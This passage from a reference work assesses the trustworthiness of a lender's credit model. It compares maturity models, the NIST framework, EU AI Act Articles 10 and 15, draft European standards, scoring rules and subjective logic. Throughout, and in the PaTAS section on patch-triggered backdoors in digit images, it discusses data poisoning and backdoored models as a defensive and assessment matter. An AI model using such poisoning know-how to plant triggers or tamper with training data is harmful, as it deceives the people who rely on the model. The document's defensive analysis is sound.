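A shorter scheme comes mainly from Sandia and Los Alamos, two US national laboratories. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, score a system from 1 to 4 on performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. The scores always refer to a particular task and user, since an analyst who tracks nuclear weapons needs more assurance than a curious student. To reach a level, a system must meet all the criteria listed for it. Two of the five dimensions matter most here:

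| Level | Bias and robustness | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not addressed | Nobody measures or considers them | No safeguards against misuse, and no attention to security |
| 2. Basic | Developers have identified the main possible sources of bias, and have measured at least one kind of bias and one kind of robustness | Third parties run defences that the user cannot verify |
| 3. Systematic | Developers have measured several kinds for the task, and users know the biases and the conditions under which the system works | Testers have attacked the system, trusted parties run some defences, and users know where the training data came from |

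Level 4 is an aspiration for most systems. For bias, it includes an estimate of how much error each known source causes.

Steinmetz and colleagues pair bias with robustness because they define bias as systematic error that makes performance inconsistent. By this definition, a biased model works well in some settings and badly in others, as does a model with low robustness. The argument holds for a model that fails on group B because its training data had too few examples from that group. It works less well for a model trained on prejudiced loan officers' decisions. That model may be consistently biased, refusing good applicants from group B at the same rate in every branch and every year.

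The pairing also affects the score. If the lender measured its approval gaps thoroughly but never tested robustness, it would miss one of the criteria for level 2. It would stay at level 1, "not addressed", and a reader of the score would conclude that nobody had looked for bias.

The scheme lists poisoning under safety and security, in a long list of possible attacks. The list also includes "data bias" among attacks on data collection, so the scheme treats a fault that is often unintentional as a hostile act, as does the joint guidance from the security agencies. The scheme does not score data quality. The nearest criterion, at level 3, covers the sources of the training data. The lender could meet it even with 100 planted records in its file, because "applications submitted through our website" would accurately describe where they came from.

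A high score means that the developers know a lot about a system, not that the system is good. A lender that had measured a 10-point gap precisely and told its loan officers about it could score well on bias. Knowing about the gap would help an officer decide when to rely on the model, but an applicant from group B would still face it.

### The American framework

Outside Europe, the best-known scheme is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST published the first version in January 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (NIST, 2026) describes the American approach to standards as "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary".

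The framework divides the work into four functions. An organisation assigns responsibility (govern), works out the context and what could go wrong (map), tests for it (measure) and acts on the results (manage). The framework also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "secure and resilient", which covers data poisoning, and "fair, with harmful bias managed". It distinguishes bias from institutions, from data and calculation, and from human thinking, and notes that all three can arise without intent to discriminate. Data quality matters most directly to the characteristic called "valid and reliable", though it is not a separate characteristic.

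The 2023 version warns that dealing with each characteristic separately does not make a system trustworthy, and that trade-offs between them are normal. One of its examples is a privacy technique that lowers accuracy when data are sparse, which can in turn affect fairness. It leaves the organisation to decide which trade-offs to accept. Two lenders could both say they had followed the framework, even if one kept the filter and accepted worse results for group B while the other restored the 200 records and accepted a higher risk of poisoning.

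| Scheme | Data quality | Poisoning | Bias | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer catalogue | A heading under measures in each risk area | Closest to safety and security | Fairness | Final cross-dimensional step |
| Maturity model | No score, only a criterion on data sources | Safety and security | Paired with robustness | Separate scores, left to developers and users to discuss |
| NIST framework (2023) | Closest to "valid and reliable" | "Secure and resilient" | "Fair, with harmful bias managed" | Left to the organisation |

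All three schemes separate poisoning from bias, and none treats data quality as a component with its own result. An assessor using any of them has to add a check of how the lender's defences affect each group.

### Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act covers data quality and bias in Article 10 and poisoning in Article 15. Article 10, whose text Davenport reproduces, applies to the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems. These data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose.

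No real file is free of errors, and the lender's audit put its wrong labels at about 3 per cent. The lender can comply with some errors left, provided it can show that it did what was possible. The Act requires the data to be "sufficiently" representative but gives no number for this. Whether 1,000 records from group B are sufficient depends on how well the model works for that group. The article allows several datasets to meet the standard together, so the lender could add records from elsewhere. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system, which a lender would have to consider before using its model in another country.

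Article 10 also lists what data governance has to cover:

- design choices, and assumptions about what the data measure
- how the developer collected the data and where they came from
- preparation, including labelling and cleaning
- whether enough suitable data are available, and what is missing
- an examination for possible biases, with measures to detect, prevent and reduce them

The duty on bias covers only the serious kinds for which the Act also permits the use of sensitive personal data, not every statistical bias. Article 10 does not mention poisoning, although records of where the data came from are also the best evidence against tampering. Nor does it specify whether cleaning or bias mitigation should come first.

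Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph requires measures against data poisoning and against model poisoning, which here means tampering with pre-trained components. The measures have five aims. For the loan model, the lender might prevent poisoning by restricting who can add records, detect it with an anomaly check, respond by stopping a training run when the check fails, resolve it by removing the planted records and retraining, and control it with a voting method that limits the damage from any that remain. The measures are required only "where appropriate", so the lender can leave out any that do not suit its system.

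The paragraph refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties". This clearly covers an outsider who files false applications, but it may not cover a clerk who abuses a valid password, even though the clerk could do the same damage.

The fourth paragraph of Article 15 also addresses bias, in the form of feedback loops, where a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. A lender that refuses good applicants from group B never sees them repay, so its next training file contains fewer examples of success from that group. Article 10 refers to the same problem, so if a team gives Article 10 to its data staff and Article 15 to its security staff, each group could easily assume that the other is handling it.

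The two articles can conflict. Deleting 500 suspicious records is a measure against poisoning under Article 15, but it makes the lender's file less representative of group B. Neither article gives one duty priority over the other. On a plain reading, both apply to the data the model learns from, so the records left after filtering must still be sufficiently representative.

Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to dealing with such conflicts. It requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact and to find an appropriate balance between the measures that fulfil them. Unlike the voluntary schemes' advice, this obliges providers to look for conflicts, but the article does not define an appropriate balance.

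For credit scoring, the provider normally carries out the Act's conformity assessment itself, so no independent body has to examine the loan model before the lender uses it. The lender's own records of these decisions are therefore the main evidence an authority would later inspect.

### The draft European standards

The Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing at the European Commission's request. Providers do not have to follow these standards. But if the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, public authorities must then prove otherwise if they dispute this.

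Three of the drafts match the three questions about training. The dataset standard, prEN 18284 ("pr" marks a draft), defines ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to CEN-CENELEC. These are almost the same properties that Article 10 names. The bias standard, prEN 18283, covers how to assess and treat bias from data and from design choices. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, supports Article 15(5).

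According to CEN-CENELEC, the scope of the bias standard includes bias that the provider and the user of a system do not want. If an attacker poisons the loan file so that the model refuses more people from group B, the lender does not want that result, so the attack would come under the bias standard as well as the cybersecurity standard.

Davenport's June 2025 outline of the dataset standard shows how the committee meant to connect the three standards. Its clauses on poisoned data and poisoned annotations (labels) referred to the cybersecurity standard, and its clauses on removing bias from data and annotations referred to the bias standard. For both data and annotations, the clause on poisoning came just before the one on debiasing. That is also the sensible order of work, although the clause numbering need not imply one.

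The outline of the bias standard had parts on reducing bias in raw data and in annotations, but none on poisoning. The only interactions it listed were with risk management and quality management. Davenport wrote "help welcomed" beside the clause on measures of bias, so the committee was still looking for expertise on a central question.

The cybersecurity draft of May 2026 is further along. It has five clauses each on data poisoning and model poisoning, one for each aim in the Act, followed by clauses on testing and acceptance criteria. A provider that cannot reasonably use a technique may choose another if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC states in the draft that the standard does not replace requirements on data governance or fundamental rights, so a lender could not defend the loss of 200 people from group B by saying it had followed the standard.

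None of the draft's clause headings is about how a defence affects particular groups. An annex covers interaction with other standards, but it is "informative", meaning it offers guidance and sets no requirements. The October 2025 draft on quality management, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), had a similar informative annex on how the harmonised standards fit together. The committee is also preparing a technical report on the same subject. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes the report as an aid to organisations that apply the standards.

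The drafts mostly refer to one another, and the available outlines contain no rule for cases where fixing a problem covered by one standard causes a problem covered by another. Such a rule would most likely appear in the risk-management standard, prEN 18228. It covers both safety and fundamental rights, and ETUC reports that it sets out methods for judging whether a set of measures as a whole reduces risk to an acceptable level. A lender could treat its filter as one of those measures and count the harm to group B as a risk that the filter creates.

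*Standardised bias?*, an article about the Act and the standards bodies, criticises the arrangement more broadly, arguing that Article 10 sets out important principles but leaves many of its difficult normative questions, including how to assess and reduce bias, to technical committees. The objection is stronger for the choice between fairness measures, which engineering expertise cannot settle, than for matters such as how to log changes to a dataset.

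Outsiders also find the work hard to follow because confidentiality rules cover the unfinished projects. On 27 November 2026, EU Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency around the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### The legal position at the end of 2026

The standards are late. A presentation from the Council of the EU shows that the deadline for CEN and CENELEC to deliver them moved from April 2025 to August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin that same month, which would have left developers no time to adapt.

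In July 2026 the EU postponed those duties. According to the amending regulation, delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the Act's listed fields, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) notes that the obligations on data governance, risk management and human oversight for the listed fields stay the same. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says that the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

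The five standards most relevant to the lender are at different stages:

| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published by July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Open for public comment until the end of July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent out for comment in May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft dated November 2026 |
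| prEN 18284 | Datasets | In development in July 2026 |

The one finished standard, on quality management, failed its first vote, which closed in January 2026. Too few national members supported the draft, and those that did represented too little of the population. The draft drew 1,288 comments. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that it was revised and then went to a formal vote. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, listed it as published.

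A standard creates the presumption of conformity once it is cited in the Official Journal, not when CEN and CENELEC publish it. The Commission checks whether a finished standard reflects the law before submitting it for citation. The cybersecurity and bias standards are still drafts, so the lender cannot yet rely on either for that presumption. The published standard covers only the lender's procedures.

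A lender preparing now can work from the Act's text and use the drafts as a guide to what may come. It should be careful about building a whole process around any one draft, given how many comments the quality-management draft attracted.

### Evidence on schemes in use

There is little evidence that any of these schemes finds the faults it is meant to find. Steinmetz and colleagues tried their own maturity model on two combinations of system and task. This shows that people can fill in the scores, but not that different assessors would give the same ones or that users would then rely on the system more sensibly. The expert group's list had a much larger pilot, but participation in a pilot doesn't show that the list would catch a poisoned dataset.

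Steinmetz and colleagues also compared the factors in a dozen earlier models of trust, including the expert group's guidelines. Reliability and transparency each appeared in seven, security in four and fairness in two. This helps explain why schemes place the three components so differently. Many of these models describe what makes people trust a machine, and a user can trust a system without knowing how it treats other people.

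There is no record of results under the AI Act yet, because its high-risk duties have not begun to apply. The most useful evidence before then would come from a blind trial. Organisers could give several teams the same loan file, with 100 planted records and a known number of wrong labels, and have each team follow a different scheme. They could then count the planted records and wrong labels each team found, and the genuine records from group B it deleted.

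## Combining the findings into one judgement

The assessor now has several findings about the lender's model and must decide whether people have good reason to rely on it. Suppose the assessor scores each component between 0 and 1. Data quality scores 0.97, the share of labels the loan officer confirmed in the audit. Fairness scores 0.75, group B's approval rate divided by group A's. Protection against poisoning scores 0.40, the assessor's own judgement after looking at the lender's controls.

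### Three scoring rules

A weighted average multiplies each score *s<sub>i</sub>* by a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and adds the results:

$$S=\sum_i w_i s_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

The assessor could instead use the lowest score, or set a separate pass mark for each component. In the table, these are 0.95 for quality, 0.80 for protection and 0.80 for fairness (the "80 per cent rule").

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
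|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | (0.97 + 0.40 + 0.75)/3 = 0.71 | Passes a mark of 0.70 |
| Lowest score | 0.40 | Fails a mark of 0.70 |
| Separate pass marks | 0.97 against 0.95, 0.40 against 0.80, 0.75 against 0.80 | Quality passes, protection and fairness fail |

The average depends heavily on choices unrelated to the model. If protection counts double, the average drops to 0.63 and the model fails. If the lender measures fairness by equal opportunity, the ratio is 70/80 and the average rises to 0.75. The scores also have no common unit. One is a share of records, one is a ratio of two rates and one is a judgement, so a difference of 0.1 in one is not necessarily equivalent to a difference of 0.1 in another.

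Averaging makes sense where a strength makes up for a weakness. More records can compensate for scattered label errors, for example, because random mistakes partly cancel out. An average also rises with any improvement, whereas under the lowest-score rule the lender gets no credit for correcting its labels while protection stays at 0.40. The lowest score is also often low because of measurement error. If each of three scores had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly falling below the mark, a sound system would fail the lowest-score rule 27 per cent of the time. With ten scores, that would rise to 65 per cent.

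Strength in data quality, fairness or protection against poisoning mostly doesn't make up for weakness in the other two. Correct labels don't help a good applicant from group B whom the model refuses, and an attacker with a working backdoor can exploit the model even if nothing else is wrong with it. If the three scores were averaged with equal weights, a model with perfect quality and fairness would pass even if protection scored 0.10.

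*A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues, 2023) proposes something close to separate pass marks. It builds on the Fraunhofer catalogue but has assessors examine the data first, including its quality, coverage and representativeness. As in the catalogue, they judge each dimension against its own criteria before considering the dimensions together. Finally, they decide whether the overall risk has fallen as far as required.

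Separate pass marks are the better default here, provided the lender sets them before it sees the results. A single score of 0.71 doesn't show whose interests the model serves, and a loan officer who worries about defaults needs different information from an applicant who fears a wrongful refusal. The lender has to make one decision, but it can publish that decision with the separate results and its reasons. There is still a case for a single score, because a buyer comparing forty products needs some way to rank them, and people who receive three numbers will probably combine them in their heads using unwritten weights.

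### Subjective logic

A score of 0.40 could mean that the assessor found serious weaknesses or very little evidence either way. Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang introduced in 1997, distinguishes these cases. It splits a judgement, called an opinion, into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to one. *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* describes an opinion as a probability with a second layer of uncertainty.

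When the evidence consists of *r* observations in favour and *s* against, the opinion is

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

where *W*, the prior weight, is usually 2. A fourth number, the base rate *a*, is the probability that someone would assign before seeing any evidence. The expected probability is then

$$P=b+a\,u$$

In *Belief Calculus*, Jøsang uses the example of an urn with unknown numbers of red and black balls. After seven red draws and one black one, the opinion that the next ball will be red has belief 0.7, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.2. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability of red is 0.8.

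In the label audit, 388 labels were right and 12 were wrong, which gives belief 0.965, disbelief 0.030 and uncertainty 0.005. For protection, suppose access to the file is well controlled and nothing suggests tampering, but nobody has tried to attack the system. The assessor might then settle on belief 0.40, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 0.60. Solving the formulas for *r* gives 2 × 0.40/0.60, so this opinion represents only about one and a third favourable observations and is a reason to investigate further. If disbelief were 0.60 and uncertainty 0, belief would still be 0.40, but there would be a great deal of evidence against the lender's controls, which would be a reason to reject the model.

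The expected probability for protection is 0.70 with a base rate of 0.5, and nearly half of that comes from the base rate. It would be 0.94 with a base rate of 0.9 and 0.46 with a base rate of 0.1. Since nobody knows how often attackers poison loan files, the assessor should report the base rate along with the result.

The uncertainty figure also covers less than its name suggests. It is only 0.048 for the 40 records from group B, of which 37 were right and three wrong, yet the Wilson interval for the error rate ran from 2.6 to 20 per cent. The figure doesn't include the chance that the evidence itself is misleading. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues apply the same formulas to pictures that 50 people had labelled, in *Quantifying Dataset Trustworthiness from Labeling Bias Using Subjective Logic*. If 46 of them chose the majority label, the belief that it is correct is 0.885. Using five labels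 per picture instead of 50 raised average uncertainty from 0.04 to 0.29. Like kappa, though, these figures measure only agreement between labellers.

### The opinion "accurate and unpoisoned"

The assessor may want one opinion on whether the data are accurate and also unpoisoned. Jøsang and McAnally (2005), in *Multiplication and comultiplication of beliefs*, developed the rule for combining two opinions, *x* and *y*, with "and":

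$$b=b_xb_y+\frac{(1-a_x)\,a_y\,b_xu_y+a_x(1-a_y)\,u_xb_y}{1-a_xa_y}$$

$$d=d_x+d_y-d_xd_y$$

$$u=u_xu_y+\frac{(1-a_y)\,b_xu_y+(1-a_x)\,u_xb_y}{1-a_xa_y}$$

If the audit is *x*, protection is *y* and both base rates are 0.5, belief is 0.386 + 0.194, or about 0.58. Disbelief is about 0.03 and uncertainty is about 0.39.

A belief of 0.58 is odd because belief in "unpoisoned" alone was only 0.40, and data cannot be more likely to be both accurate and unpoisoned than to be unpoisoned. Belief rises because the base rate for the combined statement is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each unit of uncertainty therefore adds less to the expected probability, and the rule compensates by turning some uncertainty into belief. The expected probability does fall, from 0.70 to 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.39, or about 0.68, so an assessor should compare expected probabilities rather than beliefs.

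Reading an opinion as a range of probabilities avoids this problem. Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014), in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, argue that an opinion without its base rate is equivalent to the range from *b* to 1 − *d*. This range is 0.40 to 1.00 for protection and 0.965 to 0.970 for accuracy. Multiplying the ends gives a combined range of 0.39 to 0.97, which shows much more plainly how little the assessor knows. Dezert and colleagues note that some of the literature on subjective logic rejects this reading, on the grounds that nobody can be certain of the bounds on a real event's probability. They criticise how subjective logic constructs opinions and merges sources, but do not address its multiplication rule.

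The two statements also have different subjects. The audit supports the claim that a label picked at random is right, while the protection opinion concerns the whole file. The assessor found 12 errors, so the file does contain wrong labels. A report should therefore spell out the combined statement, for instance "a randomly chosen label is right, and nobody has planted records in the file".

### Shared evidence

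The rule for "and" assumes that the two opinions are independent. According to *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), this requires that their evidence does not overlap. The lender's evidence may well overlap. For example, one access log might show both that an officer checked each label and that nobody edited the file afterwards. If someone forged the log, both conclusions would lose their support.

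If an assessor gives two statements a probability of 0.70 each, multiplying them gives a 0.49 probability that both are true. But if the statements are always either both true or both false, the correct figure is 0.70, and if one tends to be true when the other is false, it can be as low as 0.40. Protection and fairness may be related in the second way, because a strict filter can remove more planted records but also more of group B's. Multiplication would then overstate the probability of "unpoisoned and fair".

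Overlap causes another error when an assessor merges two opinions on the same statement. Subjective logic offers cumulative fusion, which adds up the evidence from independent sources, and averaging fusion for sources that depend on each other. If two reports describe the same audit of 400 labels, cumulative fusion counts 800 labels and cuts uncertainty from 0.005 to 0.0025 without any more labels being checked.

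### "Not biased" as "accurate and representative"

*Assessing Trustworthiness of AI Training Dataset using Subjective Logic* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) uses these tools to judge a dataset. An assessor states a claim, breaks it into parts that evidence can support, turns the evidence for each part into an opinion, and combines the opinions. The paper's main example is the claim that a dataset is not biased, which it defines as "accurate and representative".

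One test measured a single aspect of representativeness, the balance between classes, in a German collection of more than 50,000 pictures of 43 types of traffic sign. If every type were equally common, each would make up 2.3 per cent of the pictures. The test accepted any share within two percentage points of that, so a type with a seventh of an equal share still counted as balanced.

| | Original pictures | After adding artificial pictures of rarer signs |
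|---|---|---|
| Belief, disbelief, uncertainty | 0.50, 0.11, 0.39 | 0.64, 0, 0.36 |
| Accuracy on warning signs | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Accuracy on other signs | 90.0% | 91.7% |

The opinion improved and the accuracy gap narrowed from 5.2 to 3.7 points, although the researchers do not report how much these figures vary between training runs. Uncertainty fell because their formula for this test depends on the number of pictures. But the program had made the new pictures by blending existing ones, so they added no evidence about real signs.

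Another test divided the pictures among 100 imaginary manufacturers and removed all warning signs from a growing number of them. Accuracy on warning signs eventually fell from 82 per cent to zero. Belief calculated from the pooled data fell slowly until about 60 manufacturers had no warning signs. It fell steadily when each manufacturer was scored separately, so that method would have revealed the problem earlier.

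These tests support the claim that the method can detect unbalanced classes, but not the definition of "not biased", which fails for the loan model. Group B's records can be accurate and in the right proportion but still be too few, or too uninformative, for the model to learn from. And if "creditworthy" means whatever a past loan officer decided, a label counts as accurate even when the decision was prejudiced.

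Making data less representative can also help a small group. The artificial traffic signs did this, since real roads don't have equal numbers of all 43 signs. Ouattara and colleagues acknowledge that imbalance can reflect the real world, and suggest comparing datasets with real frequencies in future. Accuracy and representativeness are useful evidence about bias, but an assessor still has to compare the finished model's decisions and mistakes between groups.

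### Carrying trust through a network

An opinion about a dataset does not show which of a model's answers depend on its doubtful records. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, present a system for tracing this, which they last revised in October 2026. It runs alongside a neural network and keeps an opinion on every parameter:

1. The assessor supplies opinions on the features and labels of the training records. Without any information, these are fully uncertain.
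2. During training, the system checks how strongly the records push each parameter. It counts weak pushes as evidence for the parameters and strong ones as evidence against, and gives this evidence less weight if the labels are doubtful.
3. It also takes the opinions on features and labels into account, using the lower of the two beliefs and the higher of the two disbeliefs.
4. For each new input, it combines the opinions along the path that the input takes through the network and returns an opinion on the answer.

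Step 3 is a lowest-score rule for opinions, so good labels cannot raise belief above what the evidence on protection supports. For the lender's label audit and protection, the rule gives belief 0.40, disbelief 0.03 and uncertainty 0.57.

To test the system on poisoning, the researchers used pictures of handwritten digits. They poisoned a third of the training pictures by adding a small patch and switching the labels of 6s and 9s.

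| Test pictures | Accuracy | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, clean | 98.0% | 0.884 | 0 | 0.116 |
| 6, clean | 97.6% | 0.503 | 0 | 0.497 |
| 6, with patch | 1.0% | 0.503 | 0 | 0.497 |

The model recognised clean 6s about as well as clean 3s, but belief was much lower for the 6s because the model had learned them partly from poisoned pictures. An accuracy test would not reveal this difference. But belief was the same for clean and patched 6s, although the model got almost all the patched ones wrong. The researchers had also told the system which labels and pixels to distrust, so the low belief partly reflects what they already knew.

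They then estimated the pixel opinions from data instead. Belief was still lower for the poisoned class (0.499 against 0.780), and the pixel opinions alone separated patched from clean pictures perfectly when clean pictures were available for comparison. With the poisoned training set as the reference, the detection score fell to 0.73 for one digit and 0.67 for the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

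The system can also check for wrong labels without test data. When the researchers corrupted 10 per cent of the digit labels, belief dropped from 0.998 to 0.682. It stayed there at 30 and 50 per cent, so the drop shows that some labels are wrong but not how many. Belief drops because nearly every batch of 128 training records contains a wrong label. At the lender's 3 per cent error rate, about 98 per cent of such batches would contain at least one, so honest mistakes would probably lower belief too. A simpler check, similar to confident learning, estimated the corruption rate almost exactly, but it needs the training data.

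The results also depend on the opinions the assessor supplies. In a test on breast cancer records, belief was 0.28 when the researchers rated the degraded data as fully uncertain. It fell to 0.11 when they rated the same data as 0.25 belief, 0.25 disbelief and 0.50 uncertainty. Ouattara and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the combination rules, under which repeated disbelief accumulates.

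The researchers tested PaTAS on small and medium-sized networks, mostly with images, and left transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to future work. PaTAS needs access to the model's parameters and does not guarantee protection against an attacker. The researchers also do not claim that its opinion on a single parameter is reliable. For now, PaTAS is better suited to deciding which part of a model to investigate than to passing or failing the model.

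### The loan assessment from start to finish

The following sequence is this reference's own synthesis of the methods in the earlier sections, not a published scheme. It uses separate pass marks.

1. Purpose. The model will judge people who apply from now on. The lender writes down what loan officers and applicants should be able to rely on, sets test data aside, and fixes the pass marks before anyone sees a result. Suppose it allows at most 5 per cent wrong labels in each group and a gap of at most 5 points in approval rates among good applicants. A trial attack may succeed at most 5 points more often than it would by chance on an unpoisoned model.
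2. Provenance. The assessor traces where the records came from and who can change them, then alters one record in a test copy to see whether training stops. Any purchased language model gets a scan. None of this rules out false applications filed through the lender's website, so the opinion on protection is 0.40, 0 and 0.60.
3. Quality by group. The officer's audit finds 2.5 per cent wrong labels in group A and, after a larger sample, 7.5 per cent in group B. The lender corrects the entries that bank statements contradict and asks applicants for missing incomes. It does this before a program deletes anything.
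4. Sanitisation, with removals by group. The filter flags 20 per cent of group B's genuine records and 2.4 per cent of group A's. Staff set the flagged records aside and restore those that outside documents confirm.
5. Bias before and after. The lender trains one model with the flagged records and one without, and has both judge the same test applicants, so any difference in their decisions comes from the filter or from chance in training. It then calculates new weights for group B from the remaining records, since mitigation comes last, as in MLClean, and measures the gaps again.
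6. A trial attack on the final pipeline. The testers plant their own records and leave the filter, the weights and any fairness constraint switched on.
7. Decision and monitoring. The lender compares each result with its pass mark and records who accepted any remaining risk.

The trial attack has to come after mitigation because the weights can undo some of the filtering, which a test of the filter alone would miss. Suppose the filter leaves ten planted records in the file, all from group B, and staff have not restored any of the group's 200 flagged records. Giving the two groups equal total weight then requires a weight of about 10.7 on each group B record. The ten planted records now count as much as 107 records from group A, slightly more than all 100 planted records did before filtering and weighting.

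In the earlier trial, the attack succeeded in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for a model without the testers' records, so the highest acceptable rate is 9 per cent. Suppose the attack on the final pipeline succeeds in 24 per cent of cases, and the gap between groups is still the one from the 1,000 test applications:

| Check | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, group A | 2.5% (1.3 to 4.7) | 5% | Pass |
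| Wrong labels, group B | 7.5% (5.3 to 10.5) | 5% | Fail |
| Gap among good applicants | 10 points, with a margin of 12 | 5 points | Not established |
| Trial attack | 24% | 9% | Fail |

The lender should not use this model yet, even if officers review every refusal. Their review would protect good applicants from group B, but a backdoor that approves bad loans would still work because no officer would check the approvals.

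Each result points to a specific repair. Officers have checked 400 of group B's 1,000 labels and can check the other 600. The lender needs about 910 test applicants from group B to measure the gap to within 5 points. It also has to strengthen the filter or limit how much weight a single record can receive. Every repair except the larger test changes the training data or the weights, so the lender then has to repeat the later steps, starting with the removals by group if any labels have changed.

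Once the model is in use, the lender tracks approval rates by group each month and repayment rates as loans end. It can also keep making a few loans to randomly chosen applicants whom the model would refuse. The lender needs to recount removals by group each time it retrains the model, and to run another trial attack whenever the filter, the weights or a purchased component changes. It should decide in advance which results would make it suspend the model, because it will be under more pressure to explain away a bad figure once the business depends on the model.
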